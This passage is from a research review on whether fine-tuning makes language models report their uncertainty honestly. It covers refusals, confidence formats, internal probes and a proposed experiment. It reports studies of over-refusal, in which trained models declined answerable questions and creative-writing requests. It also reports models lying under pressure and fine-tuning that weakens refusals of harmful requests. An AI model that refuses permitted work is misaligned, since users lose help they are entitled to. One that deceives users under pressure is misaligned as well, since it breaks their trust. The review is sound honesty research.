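Deleting claims made both models more truthful and less informative. Flagging them left Llama's answers almost unchanged, as intended, but made Qwen's worse on both measures. Wu and colleagues found no significant average effect of flagging across all their training mixtures and both test sets, but Qwen's truthfulness on biographies fell by about 5 points in three of the four mixtures without general-purpose examples.

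The flags were a poor indication of which claims were false. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of false claims flagged and the share of true claims left unflagged, was 50% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. The models were better at flagging the claims that the uncertainty score marked as doubtful, at 57% to 72%. They had partly learned the uncertainty score used to label their training data, but that score often failed to identify false claims.

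*Stick to What You Know* tested Recall Rewrite, a stricter way to remove unfamiliar claims. For each factual claim in a training answer, another model writes five questions, and the base model answers each question twice. Recall Rewrite keeps the claim if the base model's answers support it consistently enough. It then rewrites the training answer without the unfamiliar claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

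The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on each kind of data and asked it about 500 varied subjects (WildHalu) and 500 people. The counts of unsupported claims below follow from the published counts and percentages of supported ones:

| Test | Training | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHalu | Ordinary SFT | 8,059 | about 2,460 | 2 |
| | UNITcut | 8,111 | about 1,880 | 0 |
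| | Recall Rewrite | 6,157 | about 1,160 | 55 |
| Biographies | Ordinary SFT | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 4 |
| | UNITcut | 5,043 | about 6,140 | 3 |
| | Recall Rewrite | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 252 |

UNITcut removed a quarter to a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. Recall Rewrite removed far more errors from the biographies, but on WildHalu it removed about 1,900 supported claims and only 1,300 unsupported ones. Its factuality score on biographies rose from 34% to 76%, but that score counts each refusal as fully supported. The biographies it did write averaged about 52%, and their subjects were probably easier, since almost all the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model made things up.

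Recall Rewrite also made the model refuse more questions it should have answered. On RefuNQ, it raised the refusal rate from 51% to 79% on unanswerable questions and from about 24% to 47% on answerable ones.

A controlled test shows that the content of ordinary answers can affect how often a model refuses. The researchers kept 1,777 answers and 302 refusals in the training data and changed only which factual claims the answers contained. The trained model refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies when the base model knew all the claims, 13 when it knew half, and 4 when it knew none. Training on answers full of unfamiliar facts apparently makes a model answer whether or not it knows, and this can outweigh the effect of the refusal examples. Extra weight on unfamiliar names and dates might therefore make a model less willing to say it doesn't know. The known-claims answers were also somewhat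 longer, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference.

### Safeguards

The best-supported safeguard against accuracy loss in SFT is to keep training on the rest of the answer, as CalibSFT does. Qwen3-8B's mathematics accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.5% after CalibSFT, so the method avoided nearly all of the loss that came with training on confidence alone. Accuracy on general questions rose from 45.4% to 46.4%.

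CalibSFT also masks wrong solutions, which addresses the problem Hager and colleagues faced, but masking made no difference to accuracy in Wang and colleagues' comparison. This may be because the wrong solutions came from the model itself, so imitating them changed little. Masking could matter more when the errors come from another source. In self-report training, supplied errors caused many more false answers than the model's own errors did.

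Training on answers from the current model also seems to help. When Ma and colleagues trained confidence on answers that did not come from the current model, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.223. They used reinforcement learning, but SFT can also keep its answers current by generating new examples between rounds, as *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* did.

The evidence for mixing in ordinary examples is weaker. Wu and colleagues added LIMA, a set of general-purpose answers, to their training data. In three mixtures without LIMA, flagging had made Qwen's biographies less truthful than ordinary SFT did. With LIMA, it no longer did so, but mostly because ordinary SFT did worse. The flagged models scored 45–46% without LIMA and 44–50% with it.

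Refusals also spread in *Stick to What You Know*, even though Recall Rewrite kept opinions and other content that needs no factual knowledge in the training answers. The trained model refused 30 of 541 instruction-following prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. Those refusals explain its entire drop on that benchmark, from 57.5% to 54.3%. On the prompts it answered, it followed instructions about as well as the model trained with ordinary SFT.

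## Evidence on whether training changes the disposition or only the wording

A model that declines creative writing after training on factual refusals has generalised, but it has not become more honest, because it could have written the poem. The spread of a trained behaviour is therefore weak evidence of an honest disposition. A better test changes one condition at a time and checks whether the model's reports still match its own information:

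| What changes | If training changed the disposition | If training changed only the surface form |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A number, a label and a decision to pass agree about the same question | Reports are informative only in the trained format |
| Task | Related judgements improve too, such as which of two questions the model is likelier to get right | The improvement stays within the trained task |
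| Instructions | The model admits ignorance without a reminder | Admissions stop when the prompt no longer asks for them |
| Pressure | The report stays the same when a false one would please the user | The report changes to suit the user |
| Internal states | Altering the model's internal evaluation of its answer alters the report | The report depends on cues in the question or template |

A failed test can be ambiguous, because a model can't report information it lacks. Most of the evidence comes from untrained models, ordinary SFT or reinforcement learning. It shows what upweighting tokens could build on, but rarely tests the effect of upweighting.

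### Numbers, labels and decisions to pass

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice to answer or pass. In the third format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and a pass scored 0.

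If the three formats expressed one underlying estimate, they would rank the questions in a similar order. Before running the test, Ghosh and colleagues set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60. They found correlations of 0.13 between number and label, −0.07 between number and decision to pass, and 0.25 between label and decision to pass.

Some of the reports contradicted each other. Answering at 90% confidence has an expected score of 0.7 points, so a model that confident should never pass. But when the models stated 90% confidence or higher, they passed 26.8% of the time.

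The correlations are low partly because the numbers varied so little, with about 87% of them at 90 or higher. This narrow range can't explain the weak agreement between labels and passes, although a yes-or-no decision also limits how high a correlation can go. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and had not been trained to state confidence, so the result is best read as a baseline that training would have to improve on.

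Other models seem more consistent. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence helped predict when it would decline to answer, even after accounting for its token probabilities. *I-CALM* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini with four paraphrases of a prompt and several confidence scales, and the model's overall calibration hardly changed. Overall calibration is a weaker test of consistency than question-by-question agreement, because a model could keep the same average error while changing its stated confidence on most questions.

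Rewording the request for confidence appears to change a model's stated confidence more than rewording other parts of the prompt does. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a stability score for stated confidence was 0.913 when the researchers reworded that request and 0.986 when they reworded other parts.

Li and colleagues found that ConfTuner kept most of its gain in AUROC when models expressed confidence in words instead of percentages, which is some evidence that training can carry over to new wording. But they compared averages and did not check whether the percentage and the word agreed on each question.

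### Rating one question and comparing two

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) test a change in task most directly in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They used ordinary SFT to train GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question and stated its confidence as a number. In the other, it saw two questions and chose the one it was more likely to get right, before answering both.

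The labels came from the models' own answers. Steyvers and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured how many agreed with the most common one. For the numerical task, the target was the accuracy they had observed at that level of agreement. For the comparison, it was the question with more agreement.

On new questions from the training datasets, rating confidence worked well. GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose by 0.17 and its ECE fell by 0.57, with no reliable change in accuracy. The next table covers three datasets that training left out, on common misconceptions, medicine and law. The last column is the chance that the model chose the question on which its sampled answers agreed more:

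| Training of GPT-4.1-mini | Rating one question: AUROC | Rating one question: ECE | Comparing two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Rating only | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Comparing only | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

Each kind of training partly carried over to new subjects but not to the other task. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines rather than two ways to express one sense of uncertainty. That is a reasonable reading, but the tasks also differ in timing. In the comparison task, the model has to choose before it has written either answer, so it has no answer to evaluate.

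Training on both ratings and comparisons improved ratings on new subjects more than training on ratings alone, which suggests that the two tasks can have something in common. The benefit varied by model. Llama's ratings also improved with joint training, but its comparisons were worse than after training on comparisons alone (0.66 versus 0.69).

One change in the experiment also affected only the surface form. When Steyvers and colleagues added a little random noise to the confidence labels, the trained GPT-4.1-mini used 81 different values on trivia questions instead of 12. Its average AUROC across the training datasets was about the same, at 0.76 with noise and 0.77 without. Confidence numbers can therefore become more varied, and seem more thoughtful, without containing more information.

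Self-report fine-tuning transferred much further, from trivia to secret objectives. Li and colleagues recommend that future work use tests in which an honest report breaks no instruction.

### Removing the instruction

A model may learn to say "I don't know" only when the prompt invites it to. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. Only half of their training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's score on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

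In the main experiments, the trained models correctly declined to answer 74% to 97% of the unanswerable questions in two test sets. So a high score on such questions can depend entirely on a sentence in the prompt.

The result may not carry over to SFT. If the model never declined without the instruction, reinforcement learning had no refusals of that kind to reward, whereas SFT can supply them as training examples. A developer could test this by including refusals both with and without the instruction in the SFT data.

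Extra weight would not replace those examples. If every refusal in the training data follows an instruction, the model can distinguish prompts that contain the instruction from those that don't, and a larger weight only strengthens its behavior when the instruction is present. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the instruction in the system prompt. This is sensible when the developer controls that prompt, but the resulting habit depends on the instruction, and a disposition would have to hold without it.

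A prompt can also produce admissions of ignorance that the model's knowledge doesn't justify. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), instruction-tuned models chose an "Unknown" option on 34.5% of answerable questions. They chose it more often when "Unknown" was the right answer, so the choice still carried some information. Instruction tuning raised both accuracy and false abstention, so lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

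### Holding to a belief under pressure

A model has no reason to lie on a neutral quiz, so good calibration there can't establish that it will report its beliefs when it does have a reason to lie. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) measured honesty much as Ren and colleagues did, by comparing statements made under pressure with beliefs elicited earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an accuracy of 86% but an honesty score of only 69%, and about 83% of the models tested lied under pressure. These models are old, but the results show that accuracy and honesty can differ.

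*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a method that collects a model's answers under a short instruction to be honest. The method then removes the instruction and trains the model to give the same answers to pressured versions of the questions, mainly those on which it had given in. Both the best human proposal and the best one from automated researchers used this idea.

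This method, unlike training on "I don't know", teaches the model to keep a belief it already holds, and is meant to keep its answers definite in neutral conversations. Upweighting only confidence statements in neutral conversations gives the model no examples of resisting pressure, and the weighting studies of confidence discussed so far don't seem to have tested whether models resist it.

### Errors that look like knowledge

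Whether a model can learn to refuse also depends on why it makes a mistake. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, divide factual errors into two kinds:

- **Unassociated hallucinations:** the answer has little connection to what the model has learned about the subject. Asked where the little-known Brenda Johnston was born, a model might simply produce a plausible city.
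- **Associated hallucinations:** the answer comes from a strong but misleading association. A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because it has learned to connect him with that city.

Cheang and colleagues classified errors by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. In LLaMA-3-8B, 16% of all errors were associated, compared with about 29% of errors about the most popular subjects.

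They then trained the model to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced one kind of error and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It also refused 28% of questions with associated errors and 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly, so its refusals did not distinguish the two.

Training on associated errors hardly helped. The model refused only 33% of new questions of that kind and 23.5% of questions with unassociated errors.

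Internally, the model produces associated errors in much the same way as correct answers. In both cases, information about the subject flows strongly to the position where the model writes its answer, and the resulting internal states overlap. A classifier trained on those states separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. Part of this similarity follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups, but probably not all of it, because they also found it when they altered other parts of the network.

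The 82% refusal rate isn't clear evidence of self-knowledge either. The subject's popularity alone, measured by Wikipedia page views, separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, so the model could have learned to refuse questions about obscure names. Popularity did not separate associated errors from correct answers (AUROC 0.48).

Extra weight on refusals can't help the model distinguish associated errors from facts, so it would probably make the model refuse more of both.

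### What trained confidence tracks

Behaviour alone often can't show whether a model is reporting internal uncertainty or responding to a learned cue. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They compared the trained confidence with the probability the model assigned to the right option and with its consistency, meaning how strongly it concentrated its probability on any one option.

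Accuracy and consistency can differ sharply. If a model puts 97% of its probability on one of four options and splits the rest equally among the other three, its consistency score is 0.88 whether or not that option is right. Its accuracy is 97% if the option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

On questions close to the training data, trained confidence mainly followed accuracy. On more distant questions, it followed consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlations were:

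| Training and test questions | With accuracy | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, with closely related test categories | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine, with separate test topics | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when tested on science or medicine. Consistency is part of the model's own information, so a report that follows it on unfamiliar topics can be honest. Such a report still misses false beliefs that the model holds firmly, as Xi and colleagues' probe did.

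On familiar topics, the model can instead learn how often it is right, as an outside observer could. Tests that resemble the training data will then overstate its self-knowledge. Yax and colleagues found that consistency tracking appeared early in training and accuracy tracking later. Extra weight mainly speeds up learning, so it might lead the model to learn its record on particular topics sooner.

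In the headline result, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, but the first figure came from confidence numbers the models wrote and the second from a probe trained on their internal states. The comparison doesn't show how much their written confidence improved. The training also left the models unable to answer questions, so the experiment doesn't measure side effects on the main answer.

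### How a stated number connects to the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces where a model's statement of confidence comes from, mostly in Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for confidence. The model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at the line break cannot depend on the later request.

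That state still affected the model's stated confidence. When Kumaran and colleagues copied it from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the model stated lower confidence, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Copying in the other direction raised stated confidence, and copying between cases with similar confidence had much less effect.

The model also didn't seem to evaluate the answer from scratch when asked. Blocking the last position before the confidence statement from reading the question and answer had no more effect than a control. With a shorter prompt, blocking that position from reading the line break changed about 21% of the stated numbers, compared with 10% for the control. Since most numbers stayed the same, the line break is probably one of several routes.

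Gemma's internal state at the line break explained 38% of the variation in its stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities explained 10%. So even before any special training, Gemma's confidence statements drew on an evaluation of its answer. SFT could therefore plausibly strengthen an honest report instead of only adding a template.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a much weaker connection in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A simple probe of Qwen2.5-7B's internal state could predict how often the model would solve a problem, with a correlation of 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes used nearly perpendicular directions in the network, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction.

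Timing may explain much of the disagreement with Kumaran and colleagues. Miao and Ungar asked for confidence without a solution, or before one, so the model had no written answer to evaluate. They also took their measurements at the end of the prompt, before the model had started reasoning, which weakens their suggestion that reasoning disrupts confidence. The request for both a solution and a confidence must have had some effect by itself.

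Miao and Ungar call the problem a readout failure, meaning that the model has the information but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. To correct this without retraining, they adjusted the model's internal state until its stated confidence roughly matched the probe's estimate for each question. ECE on mathematics problems fell from 35 to 3 percentage points for Mistral, from 15 to 4 for Llama and from 36 to 11 for Qwen.

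This result shows that a model can have good internal information about its accuracy and still state its confidence poorly. The probe estimated the accuracy, however, so we can't conclude that the models could use that information themselves. Xi and colleagues successfully trained a model on a probe's estimates, which suggests that SFT can teach models to use this information when they state their confidence.

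Training may need to change very little inside the model. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* compared internal states before and after reinforcement learning on confidence statements and found almost the same overall structure in every layer. Training the model to insert a marker of uncertainty during its reasoning changed the later layers much more. The small change from training on confidence statements is consistent with the model learning to report an existing signal more accurately, but the structure could also stay intact if the model only learned to state lower numbers. Swapping internal states before and after training would be a better test, because an honest report should change in response to the swap.

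### Recognising harm and refusing it

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests without removing the information that distinguishes them from harmless ones. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models. They then applied the same probes, without retraining, to 138 versions of those models after SFT on harmless data. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

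They read each model at two positions, and measured how much of the original separation (d′) remained:

| Position | Versions with weaker refusals | Other versions |
|---|---|---|
| End of the user's request | 103% | 101% |
| Last token before the answer | 38% | 87% |

At the end of the request, the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as before, including one model that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. Just before the answer, the models' representations of harmful requests had moved closer to those of harmless ones. The shift was largest for the requests the model went on to comply with.

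We therefore can't tell from a refusal rate whether a model has stopped recognising harm or has only become less likely to act on that recognition. The probes show that the information is available, but they don't show that the model uses it. They were also less accurate on requests from new sources, where models with weaker refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request.

The same measurement could test the effect of extra weight on refusals. If the weight only makes refusal more likely, harmless requests near the boundary should move towards the harmful side just before the answer. Harmful and harmless requests should instead move further apart if training helps the model distinguish them. Kim and Kim's results with stock refusals make the first outcome plausible.

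### An experiment that would isolate the weight

No published experiment seems to vary only the weight on an honesty-relevant span, compare it with equal weight on unrelated tokens, and test the result under new wordings and tasks. In the closest experiment, Wang and colleagues compared equal token weights with a loss that gives half its weight to confidence. They found a large benefit, but had no control for unrelated tokens.

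A suitable experiment would start with one set of answers that end in a confidence statement, and train the same model in several ways:

| Training | What it accounts for |
|---|---|
| None | What the model could already do |
| Ordinary SFT on general instruction data | Fine-tuning of any kind |
| Ordinary SFT on the confidence data | The examples themselves |
| Extra weight on the confidence statement | The effect in question |
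| Extra weight on unrelated tokens | Uneven weighting in general |

General training data matters because it can improve honesty even when it isn't meant to. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), models trained on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset used as a control, also scored high on honesty. Training on a version of Alpaca with answers from DeepSeek had little effect, so the source of the answers may have mattered more than whether the data taught honesty.

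The comparison also needs a baseline model trained with ordinary SFT on the confidence data. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that SFT can substantially change the calibration of confidence scores, partly because a model's confidence and the quality of its output don't always change together. Comparing the upweighted model only with the model before fine-tuning would wrongly attribute that change to the upweighting.

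The developer would choose the unrelated tokens from the rest of each answer, using the same number as in the confidence statement. In a 200-token answer with a four-token statement, a weight of 10 gives either set about 17% of the total weight. The chosen tokens should start with probabilities similar to those in the statement, because a token the model already predicts well adds little to training at any weight. Choosing at random among tokens that meet this condition would avoid teaching some other skill. Wang and colleagues used random tokens in a similar way to check whether their safety tokens mattered.

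All runs on the confidence data should use the same examples, order, number of steps and learning rate, with token weights rescaled to average 1. Testing weights of 3 and 10 on each set of tokens, plus the two kinds of ordinary SFT, would require six setups, or 30 runs with five random seeds each. Chatterjee and colleagues trained far more models, 525 in total.

The tests should include questions unlike the training data and cover each change that separates a disposition from a surface form:

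- **Wording:** ask for a number, a label and a decision to pass, and measure whether they agree on each question.
- **Task:** ask which of two questions the model is more likely to answer correctly.
- **Instructions and pressure:** remove the request for confidence, then offer the model a reason to overstate it.
- **Internal states:** swap the state after one answer with that after another, and measure how the stated confidence changes.

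If extra weight helps only with percentages in the trained template, it has mainly taught the model the surface form faster. If upweighting unrelated tokens in the control helps equally, the weight on confidence isn't responsible. If temperature scaling can reproduce the gain on the ordinary SFT model, that would suggest a change in the scale of the numbers. The best evidence for a changed disposition would be better discrimination across wordings and tasks, along with a stronger response to the swapped states.

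The developer should also score the main answers for accuracy and length, using enough questions to detect small losses in accuracy. If two models are each about 60% accurate and their errors are independent, the difference between their accuracy scores on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a 2-point loss would be hard to detect. With 5,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 1 point. Testing both models on the same questions usually reduces it further.
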